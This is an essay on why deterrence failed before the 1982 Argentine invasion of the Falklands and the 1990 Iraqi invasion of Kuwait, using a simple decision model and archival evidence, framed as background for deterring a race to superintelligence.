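# Why deterrence failed in the Falklands in 1982 and Kuwait in 1990, and what that implies for deterring a race to advanced AI

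## What deterrence requires, and the two invasions in outline

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Two invasions have become standard cases of its failure. In April 1982 the military junta that ruled Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, and in August 1990 Saddam Hussein's Iraq seized Kuwait, its small, oil-rich neighbour. Both attacks went ahead even though Britain had the means to retake the islands and the United States had the means to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, as each eventually did.

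Being stronger is not enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* (Schneider, 2009) cites a count in which the weaker side started 17 of 76 conflicts between 1816 and 1974, or 22 percent. The count excludes wars that deterrence prevented, so 22 percent is not the rate at which deterrence fails.

The same problem now arises without armies on a border: whether states could deter a risk-taking rival from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether any lessons from 1982 and 1990 apply depends on exactly what failed in those years. To identify that, we need to keep a few terms distinct.

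### The terms

Deterrence depends on what the other side expects, so military strength deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it and believes it would be used. Mines laid secretly along a border can help a country defend itself, but they can't deter a neighbour who doesn't know they are there.

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, treats threats as part of a broader strategy called dissuasion, which also includes bargains and reassurance. This broader view makes sense because leaders compare an attack with the alternatives, which sometimes look worse. Still, it helps to consider threats and reassurance separately, because a defender can get one right and the other badly wrong.

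Extended deterrence aims to prevent an attack on a third party or a distant territory rather than on one's own homeland, as when the United States promised to fight the Soviet Union if it invaded Western Europe. It is usually harder than deterring an attack on oneself. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter from 1966, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Kuwait is a clear case of extended deterrence. The Falklands are a less clear one because they were British territory, but they lay 8,000 miles from Britain, and an attacker could reasonably wonder whether London would fight for them as it would for Kent.

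General deterrence is a standing posture that discourages challenges before anyone is seriously planning one, as American troops have done in South Korea for decades. Immediate deterrence is a specific warning once an attack looms. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Mazarr and colleagues consider immediate deterrence harder. By that stage the opponent has some urgent reason to move, and may already have assembled forces that it would be damaging or risky to send home.

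A defender can deter by denial, which makes the act fail, or by punishment, which makes the actor suffer for it afterwards. Most real postures mix the two. Stationing enough troops on a frontier to halt an invasion is denial, while threatening to bomb the invader's factories, whether or not the invasion succeeds, is punishment. Several of the theorists whom Mazarr and colleagues review think denial is more persuasive, because an attacker can count battalions but has to guess whether a distant government is willing to retaliate.

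Compellence uses threats to make someone undo or stop something they have already begun. Britain used it in April 1982 when it sent a fleet south, partly in the hope that Argentina would withdraw under pressure. The demand that Iraq leave Kuwait was also compellence. Schelling, who introduced the word in this sense, thought compellence was generally harder than deterrence. A deterrer makes a threat and waits, perhaps for ever, and the opponent has to make the first move. A state that wants to compel has to move first, keep up pressure it can itself bear, and set a deadline. Its demand is also less clear, because "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stop where you are" does not.

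Carrying out such a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so the target has reason to doubt it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, treats this as the central problem and lists four ways around it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, leave the target unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational.

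The first two are forms of commitment, a step that makes it damaging or difficult for a defender to back down from its threat. Schelling's example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that an enemy who had counted on its retreat must now assume it will fight. The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin similarly served as a tripwire. It could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but an attack on it would have drawn the United States, Britain and France into the war. Commitment adds evidence of resolve, the defender's willingness to accept harm to carry out its threat. Schelling argued that deterrence usually fails because someone saw a way out that the defender had neglected to close off.

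Assurance is the promise that the target will not be harmed if it holds back, and it works only if the target believes it. "One more step and I shoot" deters a man who thinks that standing still will keep him alive. If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep coming. Schelling pointed out that an opponent who expects to be attacked anyway has a reason to strike sooner.

### A simple model of the decision

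A single inequality holds most of this together. A leader attacks if

(1 − p)G − pC > S

Here p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the defender fights back effectively. G is the gain if the defender does not, C is the loss if it does, and S is the value the leader expects from not attacking. The left side is the average result of attacking, which is the gain times the chance that the defender does not fight back effectively, minus the loss times the chance that it does.

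Suppose that G = 10 and C = 30, so a war would hurt the leader three times as much as the prize would help. The left side is then 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p. If holding back leaves the leader no better or worse off, S = 0, and an attack looks worthwhile only when the leader thinks the chance of having to fight, p, is below 0.25.

Now suppose the leader expects to lose 10 by waiting, so that S = −10. The condition becomes 10 − 40p > −10, and the threshold rises to 0.5. The defender's forces and threats are the same, and the leader may believe the threats as much as before. But a one-in-three chance of effective resistance, which was more than enough to deter the leader when S was zero, is no longer enough.

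In general the threshold is (G − S)/(G + C). Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". He was writing about surprise nuclear attack, and his probability was the chance that the other side would strike first, but his threshold was also the point at which a leader is indifferent between attacking and waiting. He listed domestic setbacks, uprisings and lost prestige among the things that could upset deterrence. All of these lower the value of waiting, even if the defender's weapons don't change.

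The inequality gives a defender three levers.

- **Raise p.** A larger garrison does this by denial. A tripwire or a public pledge does it by making a response more likely. Since p is the chance of a response that is both made and effective, it combines will and ability: a leader who sees an even chance that the defender will fight, and an even chance that fighting would succeed, puts p at only 0.25.
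- **Raise C.** This is the lever of punishment, and it can be a weak one. With waiting still costing the leader 10, the defender would have to raise C from 30 to 70 to bring the threshold back down to 0.25. Heavier penalties may also be less believable, because they often cost more to inflict, in which case p falls as C rises.
- **Improve S.** Assurance belongs here, along with negotiation and anything else that makes holding back more bearable. In the example, removing the cost of waiting does as much as more than doubling the penalty.

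A step that strengthens deterrence in one way can weaken it in another. Reinforcements that are weeks away raise the p an attacker would face next month while p today is still low, which makes waiting look worse. A military build-up can also persuade a nervous leader that he will be attacked whatever he does. Mazarr and colleagues argue more generally that steps meant to deter can provoke, because their effect depends on how the target interprets them.

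The margin by which deterrence holds also matters. With S = 0 and p = 0.3, attacking is worth −2 on average, so the leader doesn't attack, but he would if S fell to −3. With p = 0.6, attacking is worth −14, so S would have to fall below −14 before he attacked. Ellsberg proposed the size of this margin as one index of how reliable deterrence is. If a leader expects waiting to be worse than losing the war (S below −30 in the example), the threat of that war cannot deter him, even if he is certain it will come.

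The model is crude. It allows only two outcomes, though real responses range from a diplomatic protest to an invasion, and it treats the decision as a single moment. Mazarr and colleagues find that the conviction that a state must attack more often grows over months or years, and that participants struggle afterwards to say when they decided. The model also assumes that leaders compare average outcomes. A risk-acceptant leader, who will take a gamble that is worse on average than a certain alternative, might attack when the model predicts restraint. Every quantity is also a belief, which historians have to infer from what leaders said and did. The model is useful for separating three questions that are easily confused: whether the attacker doubted the threat, thought the penalty bearable, or found waiting intolerable.

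### The Falklands, 1982

Britain dates its claim to the Falklands from a landing in 1690 and has governed them since 1833, except for the weeks of Argentine occupation in 1982. Argentina holds that it inherited the islands from Spain at independence and that Britain expelled the Argentine administration by force. Chatham House's *Who owns the Falkland Islands?* (2026) judges the British claim legally stronger. Most islanders were of British descent and opposed the Argentine claim.

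Argentine forces landed on the Falklands on 2 April 1982. Britain normally kept a platoon of Royal Marines there. The official inquiry, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), reports that Britain had doubled the garrison by 30 March, and *1982 Invasion of Falkland Islands* puts it at about 70 men on the night of the landing. The garrison resisted for about four hours without suffering casualties, according to the official despatch in The Gazette, and then surrendered. Argentina took South Georgia, another British island, the next day.

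The UN Security Council demanded an Argentine withdrawal on 3 April, and the first British ships sailed on 5 April. The force grew to 28,000 men and over 100 ships, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Falklands Campaign* (1982). It recaptured South Georgia on 25 April, landed troops at San Carlos on 21 May, and received the Argentine surrender at Port Stanley, the islands' capital, on 14 June. The war lasted 74 days and killed 907 people (649 Argentines, 255 British and three islanders), according to the Imperial War Museums' *A short history of the Falklands War*.

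### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq claimed Kuwait in the late 1930s, arguing that it had once belonged to the Ottoman province of Basra, and revived the claim in 1961, when Kuwait stopped being a British protectorate. Iraq recognised Kuwait's independence in 1963, but the two states never settled their border. In the summer of 1990 Kuwait had fewer than 20,000 soldiers and no American garrison. By the end of July Iraq had massed about 100,000 troops on its side of the border.

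Iraqi forces invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and overran it within two days, and Iraq annexed it later that month. The UN Security Council demanded withdrawal on the day of the invasion, imposed sanctions within a week, and in November authorised the use of force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The United States meanwhile sent troops to Saudi Arabia and built a coalition of 34 governments, according to Schneider.

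Iraq did not withdraw by the deadline. About 40 days of bombing and 100 hours of ground war then drove its army out of Kuwait. At the end of February, President George H. W. Bush called a ceasefire without going on to Baghdad, which left Saddam Hussein in power. The United States lost 148 people in action. The number of Iraqi dead is unknown, and estimates of the military dead run from a few thousand to about 100,000.

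## Why the Argentine junta thought it had to act in 1982

Three officers decided to invade the Falklands. Lieutenant General Leopoldo Galtieri was president and commanded the army, Admiral Jorge Anaya commanded the navy, and Brigadier General Basilio Lami Dozo commanded the air force. They formed the latest junta of a military regime that had ruled Argentina since a coup in March 1976 and called its programme the Process of National Reorganisation, or the Process.

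Much of the evidence about the junta's decision comes from an inquiry that the armed forces held into their own defeat. In December 1982 a new junta appointed six retired officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Benjamín Rattenbach. Their report, the *Informe Final de la Comisión de Análisis y Evaluación de las responsabilidades*, is usually called the Rattenbach Report. It was so critical that Argentina's last military ruler ordered it kept secret for 50 years, according to MercoPress' *Argentina declassifies scathing review of blunders committed during Malvinas war* (2012). One of the six leaked it anyway, and the text that the government declassified in 2012 is identical to the leaked one, according to La Nación's *La otra cara del Informe Rattenbach*. The officers saw minutes and took testimony from all three commanders, but they weren't neutral, since they believed that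 the islands were Argentine and objected to how the junta had taken them.

### The navy's project

Galtieri became president through a coup inside the regime. In December 1981 the military leadership removed General Roberto Viola after less than nine months in office, and Galtieri took over later that month, keeping command of the army. He needed the navy's support, and historians often say Anaya gave it on the understanding that Argentina would recover the islands. The evidence for this is indirect. La Nación's *Necesidad política, decisión militar* hints at a "condition" for Galtieri's presidency without documenting one. It also reports that Lami Dozo later had the matter investigated and concluded that Anaya and Galtieri had been discussing the islands since April 1981.

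Anaya's next step is better documented. In mid-December he visited the Puerto Belgrano naval base and privately ordered Vice-Admiral Juan José Lombardo, the new chief of naval operations, to study how to seize the islands. Lombardo could tell only his own senior admirals. The army and the air force heard about the idea on 5 January, according to the Rattenbach Report. Lami Dozo learned of it from Galtieri in a corridor, just before the junta met to discuss it. This sequence fits a bargain, but it would also fit an ambitious admiral pushing his own plan. Either way, the initiative came from the navy, and The Critic (2022) calls Anaya the leading advocate of war.

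### A regime in trouble

The new junta inherited an economic crisis. Output had fallen by more than 5 percent in 1981. *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* (Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen, 2001) quotes press figures from April 1982 of about 130 percent inflation, then the highest in the world, and about 13 percent unemployment, the highest in Argentina since the Second World War.

After 1976 the regime fought left-wing guerrillas with a campaign of illegal abduction and torture that Argentines call the "dirty war". At least 7,840 people are known to have passed through its secret detention centres, and the true number may be as high as 30,000. By 1979 the guerrillas had lost, which removed the regime's main justification for ruling. Factions then appeared within the military, although officers still shared a fear of being punished for these crimes if civilians returned to power.

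Open opposition was growing too. On 30 March 1982, trade unions held the largest public demonstration since the coup (McClure 2004, *The Falklands War*). The government broke it up by force and jailed Saúl Ubaldini, the leader of the main union confederation. Three days later, Argentine troops landed on the Falklands. Ubaldini soon offered to lead a union delegation to the inauguration of the islands' new military governor.

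### Stalled talks, an anniversary and Chile

The junta also had reasons that concerned the islands themselves. Britain and Argentina had been negotiating, on and off, since the UN General Assembly asked them to in 1965, and twice Argentina had seemed close to gaining sovereignty. In 1968 the two governments drafted a memorandum under which Britain would recognise Argentine sovereignty once it was satisfied that the islanders' interests were secure. The British government dropped it that December. In 1980 British ministers floated a "leaseback", in which Britain would hand over sovereignty and rent the islands back for a long period. The islanders and their allies in Parliament defeated that as well. The Rattenbach Report describes the talks as at an impasse after the foreign ministers met in September 1981.

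Argentina tried once more in early 1982, proposing a permanent commission that would meet every month. British and Argentine delegates discussed it in New York on 26 and 27 February and issued a friendly joint statement. The next day the Argentine foreign ministry published its own statement, warning that if the new system failed, Argentina was free to choose whatever procedure best suited its interests. The Rattenbach Report calls this a veiled threat that achieved nothing except to put Britain on guard.

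An approaching anniversary added pressure. January 1983 would mark 150 years since the Royal Navy removed the Argentine settlement, and the junta resolved to recover the islands by one means or another before then, according to *The Year of the Malvinas* (Malvinas is the Argentine name for the Falklands). Although the date had no military or legal significance, it mattered because another failure would be public and because, as McClure suggests, the anniversary might strengthen Britain's sense that it owned the islands.

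McClure also points to Argentina's rivalry with Chile. In 1977 an arbitration award gave Chile three disputed islands in the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America, and in 1978 the two countries nearly went to war over them. They then accepted mediation by the Pope, which Argentina expected to go against it. If Chile also claimed the sea for 200 miles around the islands, it might cut Argentina off from the part of Antarctica that Argentina claimed. In McClure's reading, the junta faced several territorial losses at once and seized the Falklands partly to make up for them.

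Anaya (1992) rejected this view in *Malvinas*, writing that the disputes with Chile and Brazil were under control in late 1981 and that only the one with Britain was getting worse. He was defending his own conduct in the article, and he even called the occupation the only possible response to British aggression. But the planning partly supports him on Chile. In March the commanders asked their staff to prepare for possible Chilean intervention, so they saw Chile as a danger that an invasion might bring on rather than a reason to invade. The junta later included Antarctica among its reasons, so the wider contest in the south probably mattered somewhat, though less than the failure of the talks.

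### From July to April

The junta took its first formal step in the first week of January 1982, at a meeting that left no minutes. The commanders reviewed the talks held since 1965 and concluded that Britain had become rigid, that the islanders had gained influence, and that Parliament was pressing for a larger garrison. They decided to step up diplomacy and ordered a study of occupying the islands in case Britain kept stalling. On 12 January they assigned the study to Lombardo, General Osvaldo García of the army and Brigadier Sigfrido Plessl of the air force. The three men had almost no assistants and wrote their papers by hand.

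The secrecy hurt the planning. A national intelligence plan drawn up in 1981 already listed war with Britain as a short-term possibility, second in priority only to conflict in the far south, but according to the Rattenbach Report, neither the junta nor its planners knew the plan existed.

The first instructions set 9 July as the earliest date for an invasion. The junta later moved this to 15 May and promised the forces at least 15 days' notice. The planners thought the operation was feasible, but had one large reservation, that it might not be if Argentina lost surprise and Britain reinforced the islands. On 16 March the commanders approved the plan and told the joint staff to work out what to do if Britain responded with force. They expected to review progress at the end of the month, and nobody was yet preparing to invade in April.

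How firmly the junta intended to invade at all is less clear. In its orders, the junta described force as a fallback. But Eduardo Roca, the new ambassador to the UN, testified that Galtieri had told him in mid-February, "I am going to take the Malvinas." On 20 March Galtieri told him that the decision had been made to occupy the islands at some future date, because there was no other way out. Galtieri, at least, seems to have given up on the talks before the crisis that determined the date of the invasion.

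That crisis began with a contract that Constantino Davidoff, an Argentine scrap metal merchant, signed in 1979 to dismantle disused whaling stations at Leith on South Georgia, about 800 miles east of the Falklands. The Argentine navy planned to take advantage of the job by landing 15 men under Lieutenant Alfredo Astiz while Davidoff's workers were there. The men would set up a supposedly scientific station, as the navy had done on another British-claimed island in 1976. The junta postponed the plan and on 16 March confirmed that it was suspended.

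Davidoff's men arrived on a naval transport on 19 March. Britain required them to report to its post at Grytviken, but they didn't, and an Argentine flag went up. Britain ordered them to leave, and on 21 March sent HMS Endurance, its Antarctic patrol ship, from the Falklands with 22 marines to remove them if necessary. The Argentine transport sailed, but about ten workers stayed. After an angry debate in the House of Commons on 23 March, the Foreign Office tried to calm matters by telling Endurance to wait at Grytviken and asking Argentina to fetch the men itself.

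By then the junta was moving the other way. On 23 March the Military Committee, in which the three commanders directed operations, code-named the invasion "Azul" (blue) and told Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez to prolong the talks with the British ambassador (Comité Militar, *Actas No.2 “M”/82*, 1982). The next day it refused to withdraw the workers, ordered Astiz's party ashore to stop Endurance from taking them, and asked García for the earliest possible invasion date (*Actas No.3 “M”/82*, 1982). The party landed just before midnight.

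On the evening of 26 March the committee ordered the invasion for 1 April, or for 2 or 3 April if necessary. The minutes, *Proceedings No.4 "M"/82* (1982), record that it told Costa Méndez to delay his answer to Britain as long as possible and to propose nothing in it, and that it excluded civilian officials from planning the government of the islands until after the landing. The committee could still cancel the invasion up to 6 p.m. on 31 March.

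Anaya later called the incident a British provocation, while some British politicians saw it as a planned Argentine invasion. The Rattenbach Report found no evidence that either government had used Davidoff's company to start a crisis. The junta's repeated postponement of the Astiz landing supports that finding, since a government looking for a pretext would have been unlikely to hold back the men best placed to create one. But once the crisis began, the junta made little effort to end it. Britain offered to let the workers stay if they went to Grytviken to have their papers stamped, which, according to the report, would have helped Argentina's legal case. Costa Méndez instead demanded talks on the sovereignty of all the disputed islands.

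### Why waiting suddenly looked worse

According to the junta's own account of the 26 March meeting, which La Nación quotes, the occupation was meant to protect Argentina's position on South Georgia, stop Britain from building up air and naval defences in the Falklands, and restart serious negotiations. The account dates from after the event and puts the junta in a good light, but the fear of reinforcement is credible because it matches the planners' earlier warning. Two more British ships had left South American ports for the Falklands on 24 and 25 March, at least one of them carrying marines. The commanders also suspected that a larger naval force was on its way, which would make the plan useless if it arrived first.

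In the model set out earlier, S, the value of waiting, fell between February and late March. In February the junta could wait to see whether the talks succeeded and still invade later, under better conditions. By late March the commanders expected to lose that option within days or weeks, although nothing had yet happened to make an immediate landing harder.

In the longer term, time favoured Argentina. Britain had announced plans to retire a large part of its surface fleet, and the Rattenbach Report says Argentina should obviously have waited until after the cuts to occupy the islands. It rejects the claim that Argentina had to act "now or never", since the country had waited 149 years and could have let the South Georgia affair pass. The report's argument assumes that Britain would have lowered its guard again and carried on with the cuts, which the junta couldn't know. But the commanders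 don't seem to have considered the question. Costa Méndez never consulted the ambassador in London about the cuts, and the ambassador didn't know about the planned occupation.

### Was it a diversionary war?

A diversionary war is one that leaders start to distract people from trouble at home. Journalists explained the invasion this way within days, and the political scientist Jack Levy later cited it as a typical example. The best direct evidence is what two naval officers reportedly said in private. On 11 December 1981 Vice-Admiral Carlos Lacoste, the interim president, told a journalist that the country's problems could easily be fixed by "invading the Malvinas". About a week later Anaya told a fellow admiral that the Process had badly deteriorated and needed something to unite society. "That element is Malvinas," he said. La Nación published both remarks long afterwards, so the wording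 may be unreliable. Even so, the timing is striking, because Anaya was ordering the first invasion study in the same weeks.

Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen think domestic politics was incidental, and they give four reasons.

- The dirty war had terrorised Argentine society so thoroughly that the regime could govern without being liked.
- The dates don't fit. Planning began in December, and the invasion fleet sailed on 28 March, two days before the union protest. A government trying to win people over would also have had little reason to beat them in the streets.
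- The public response was far greater than anyone had expected. Even the Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, whose children the regime had abducted, joined in the flag-waving.
- A wish for popularity doesn't explain why the junta stayed to fight a month later, when it could have negotiated a withdrawal.

The dates rule out the popular story that the protest caused the invasion. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that a regime in slow decline wanted a national success, which is what Anaya's remark describes. The claim that the junta didn't need popularity is also too strong. Anaya himself said the government had been working since March 1981 on a law to legalise political parties ahead of eventual elections, and officers who feared prosecution had good reason to care who won them. Surprise at the size of the crowds doesn't show that the junta expected none, and the decision to fight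 in May is a separate question from the decision to land.

The minutes give some reason to doubt the diversionary theory. When the commanders approved the national directive for the operation on 23 March, they struck out a paragraph about preparing public opinion for it. Secrecy may explain the deletion, but a junta invading mainly for the sake of public opinion might have been expected to plan that part with some care. The surviving minutes also contain nothing about unrest or the economy. However, they record only resolutions, and few officers would have put a diversionary motive in writing.

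Levy and Lily Vakili offered a different version in 1992, arguing that the audience that mattered was the armed forces themselves and that the junta hoped a patriotic campaign would hold a divided military together. This avoids the objection that the regime could ignore civilians, since no junta could ignore its own officers. It also fits the removal of Viola and the factions that appeared once the guerrillas had lost. If Galtieri did owe his position to promising Anaya the islands, he may simply have been keeping that promise. But the evidence for this version is mostly about the state of the regime. It shows that the junta could have had this motive, but not that the commanders acted on it.

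M. Taylor Fravel's *The Limits of Diversion* (2010) treats the Falklands as a case that the diversionary theory should explain easily, and concludes that the theory fails. Fravel argues that the dispute with Britain explains the invasion better, because Argentina was losing hope of getting the islands by negotiation and used force to improve its position. The record of March 1982 supports this well. Each time the junta brought the invasion date forward, it did so after a British move or in expectation of one, and it gave the order to invade before the union protest.

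Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen go further and argue that the junta calculated clearly and that its decision to risk a war was reasonable, because either side could have won. Argentina's defence spending doubled in real terms between 1972 and 1981 while Britain's hardly changed, and much of the Argentine navy's growth suited a war in the South Atlantic. By their count, Argentina committed 216 aircraft to the war and Britain committed 55. Argentina also had more ground troops, about 12,000 to Britain's 9,500, but Britain had more submarines and better-trained soldiers.

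It may have been, but there is little sign that the junta reached it by this reasoning. The totals describe forces the two sides assembled after the landing. In March the joint staff had not finished studying a possible British counter-attack, and the senior officials who testified to the Rattenbach inquiry said they had thought a massive one almost impossible. The Rattenbach Report judges that a proper comparison would have shown that Argentina could take the islands but couldn't hold them for long. A narrowing gap also gave the junta a reason to wait. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen accept that April was a bad time to invade, and attribute the haste to armed services that no civilian could restrain.

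The regime's decline and the navy's ambition therefore mainly help explain why an invasion plan existed by January, when earlier governments had put up with the same deadlock. They don't explain the date of the invasion, because in early March the junta had a plan and still preferred to wait. It stopped waiting because it expected British reinforcements, which had not yet arrived.

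## Why Saddam Hussein thought he had to act in 1990

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president since 1979, also came to believe that waiting would leave him worse off. His reasons began with money.

### Debt, oil and Kuwait

Iraq had more than $35 billion in foreign reserves in 1980, the year it invaded Iran. When that war ended in August 1988, Iraq owed more than $80 billion, about twice its annual output, and needed about $230 billion to rebuild. These figures come from *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods 2008), a study for the US military based largely on captured Iraqi records. Roughly half the debt was wartime aid from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. Saddam thought he had earned that money by keeping Iran away from those states.

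Iraq depended on oil, which brought in $13.3 billion in 1989, down from $26 billion before the war with Iran (Chardell 2023, *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*). General Wafiq al-Samarrai, then deputy head of Iraqi military intelligence, later wrote that half the oil income went to servicing debt. Saddam also kept paying for a huge army because he feared unrest if soldiers came home and found no work.

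Saudi Arabia turned much of its wartime lending to Iraq into gifts in 1989, but Kuwait did not. In January 1990 Iraq asked Kuwait's emir to cancel $8 billion of debt and grant another $10 billion for reconstruction. The total was more than Iraq's oil income for the previous year, and the emir refused.

Kuwait was also pumping more oil than it had agreed to. Its quota from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, was 1.5 million barrels a day, and by February 1990 it was producing about 2 million. It expected cheap oil to raise consumption and discourage the search for substitutes. It also owned refineries and thousands of filling stations in Europe, which did well when crude was cheap, as History News Network's *30 Years Later* points out. Saddam told other Arab leaders that every dollar off the price of a barrel cost Iraq a billion dollars a year. That was about right, since Iraq's quota of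 2.64 million barrels a day came to just under a billion barrels a year.

How desperate this made Iraq is disputed. Freij (2001), in *Self-Image and Role Definition as a Cause of War*, argues that Iraq was short of cash but not ruined, because bankers still considered it a good risk and Britain and the United States were still offering credit. By 1990, though, a bank scandal had led Washington to hold back half of a $1 billion package of farm credits, and in late July President Bush's aides concluded that oil exports would bring Saddam no quick relief. Freij's stronger point is that Saddam was spending lavishly on military projects. Iraq couldn't afford everything he wanted, but he could have scaled back his plans.

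### What the captured records can show

American forces captured a huge archive when they overthrew Saddam in 2003. The Pentagon digitised about 580,000 files, containing more than 100 million pages and several thousand hours of audio, according to War on the Rocks. The audio includes secret recordings of Saddam's meetings and phone calls, some of which appear in *The Saddam Tapes* (2011). Historians seldom have such records of a dictator. The recordings show at least that he talked about Israel and the United States in private much as he did in public, so his speeches weren't merely propaganda.

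The Iraqi records don't document the decision to invade Kuwait. Woods found no document that dates it, because Saddam made such decisions in small groups that often kept no record. Woods also warns that Iraqi officials filed detailed falsehoods when it suited them, and Chardell describes the English translations as poor and the Arabic originals as mostly unavailable.

When ministers agree with Saddam on tape, even in private meetings, their agreement is poor evidence of what they thought. The historian Amatzia Baram told a meeting at The Washington Institute (2010) that Saddam's advisers believed they survived by never giving him bad news. Woods added there that Saddam demanded raw intelligence without analysis and so had to interpret it himself. Iraqi documents from after the 1991 war should be read with even more caution. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010) describes how he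 gave his commanders the memoirs of the American and British generals who had beaten them, with orders to correct the "lies".

Saddam's later testimony has a different weakness. FBI agents held 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him in 2004, according to the National Security Archive (2009). According to the FBI, the CIA had asked for the bureau's help because it had experience in gathering statements for court. A prisoner who expected a trial had good reason to describe the invasion as self-defence. The most useful evidence therefore comes from before the invasion on 2 August 1990, especially conversations that foreign diplomats wrote down at the time.

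### The fear of an American plot

During the war with Iran, the United States had helped Iraq with intelligence and credit. In 1986 the Iran-Contra scandal revealed that the Reagan administration had also been secretly selling arms to Iran. Iraq's information minister called it "like a nightmare coming true", and Saddam told his inner circle to remember that "America has two faces". He already knew that the United States had covertly supported Kurdish rebels in Iraq in the early 1970s. He explained all this with an antisemitic theory that Jews controlled American policy, and even supposed that "Zionism" had made Reagan sell the weapons.

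Yet in 1989 he tried to get on with the new Bush administration. Iraq agreed to compensate the United States for 37 sailors whom an Iraqi pilot had killed by mistake in 1987. In June Saddam told visiting American executives, "We remember Irangate, but we are more interested in looking ahead."

That September two of Saddam's half-brothers wrote to him with opposing views of American intentions. Barzan, Iraq's envoy to the UN in Geneva, thought the Americans wanted to control the region and that "we are the only obstacle in front of them". Sabawi, who ran the intelligence service, replied that America had no interest in making an enemy of Iraq as long as Iraq left its vital interests alone. The letters are unusually good evidence because they were private, they date from nearly a year before the invasion, and the brothers' disagreement shows that the leadership hadn't yet settled on the idea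 of an American plot.

In December 1989, as Soviet power collapsed in Eastern Europe, Saddam called home his ambassadors from the communist countries to discuss what it meant for Iraq. They reasoned that if the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would give up Eastern Europe, he was unlikely to stand by Iraq, and that the United States could then dominate the UN Security Council and seize control of the Gulf oil on which Japan and Europe depended. Saddam expected this period of unchecked American power to last about five years, until Japan and a united Europe restored the balance. He gave the same forecast in a speech in November 1989, to the American diplomat John Kelly on 12 February 1990, and in another speech later that month. The American record of the Kelly meeting shows that he did not invent the forecast after the invasion to excuse it.

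Saddam expected five bad years, and he thought the United States and Israel would use them to bring him down. He therefore decided to act rather than keep quiet until they were over.

Saddam expected Israel to strike first. Israeli aircraft had destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and from late 1989 he feared a second raid, this time on his weapons plants. Samarrai, the deputy head of the intelligence directorate, recalled a "torrent of warnings" about it from Saddam's own office. Samarrai doubted the warnings and suspected that they came from the Palestine Liberation Organization, but he was too frightened to say so. In May 1990 his directorate reported that an attack was imminent. Chardell treats that report as corroboration, but it is weak because Samarrai was afraid to contradict Saddam. It does show what Saddam was reading. It remains unclear whether Israel was preparing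 a strike, though American officials told Iraq in April 1990 that they were warning Israel against one.

### From Amman to Jeddah

At a summit of the Arab Cooperation Council (Iraq, Egypt, Jordan and Yemen) in Amman on 24 February 1990, Saddam publicly warned that Israel might start a war with American encouragement and said the Arabs had to unite. In a closed session he said that Iraq needed $30 billion. According to an unnamed diplomat, he added that if the Gulf states didn't give it to him, he would know how to take it. Historians find his motives hard to separate, partly because he made the public warning and the private demand at the same summit.

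Several events in early 1990 seemed to confirm his suspicions. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, aired an editorial in Arabic that named Iraq as a secret-police state and said that history was against the rulers of such states. American diplomats insisted that it was not a call to revolt, but Saddam took it as one, less than two months after Romanians overthrew and killed their dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. In March Iraq hanged Farzad Bazoft, a London-based journalist whom it accused of spying, and drew worldwide condemnation. A week later an assassin, reportedly Israeli, killed Gerald Bull, who was designing a giant gun for Iraq. British customs officers then seized a shipment of parts that Iraq could have used in nuclear triggers.

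Saddam answered on 2 April by announcing that Iraq had binary chemical weapons, which mix their ingredients shortly before use, and that it would "make fire eat half of Israel" if Israel attacked. Samarrai thought the speech was meant for a domestic audience. Chardell reads it as a crude attempt at deterrence, as did the staff of the US National Security Council. The threat was conditional, which supports Chardell's reading. Saad al-Bazzaz, who edited a state newspaper, told Middle East Quarterly that Saddam recorded the speech a day before the broadcast, so it wasn't an outburst.

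Until then Kuwait had been a secondary grievance. Samarrai remembered Saddam raging in March that Kuwait's royal family was conspiring with the Americans, and that Iraq would be weakened by oil overproduction and hit by an Israeli strike. Samarrai published this recollection in 1997, so hindsight may have made it more coherent. In late May Saddam made the accusation in front of other Arab leaders. At a private session of a summit in Baghdad, he told the emir that Kuwait was waging a "new war" on Iraq through oil.

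In June Saddam sent Saadun Hammadi, a deputy prime minister, around the Gulf to ask for restraint. The emir promised to keep to Kuwait's quota, but his foreign minister then contradicted him. Saddam met his closest advisers on 27 June and, according to Bazzaz, told them that "we have to use another language with them".

Preparations had already begun. Woods finds that Iraqi military intelligence stepped up its studies of Kuwaiti terrain in May, and Gause, a political scientist who also draws on Bazzaz, places the first meetings to plan the invasion in mid-June. Saddam told the president of Yemen on 4 August that Iraq had had no plans against Kuwait a month earlier, which is hard to reconcile with this evidence. The transcript of that conversation is suspect, because officials were still editing it in 1993 and it has corrections in Saddam's handwriting.

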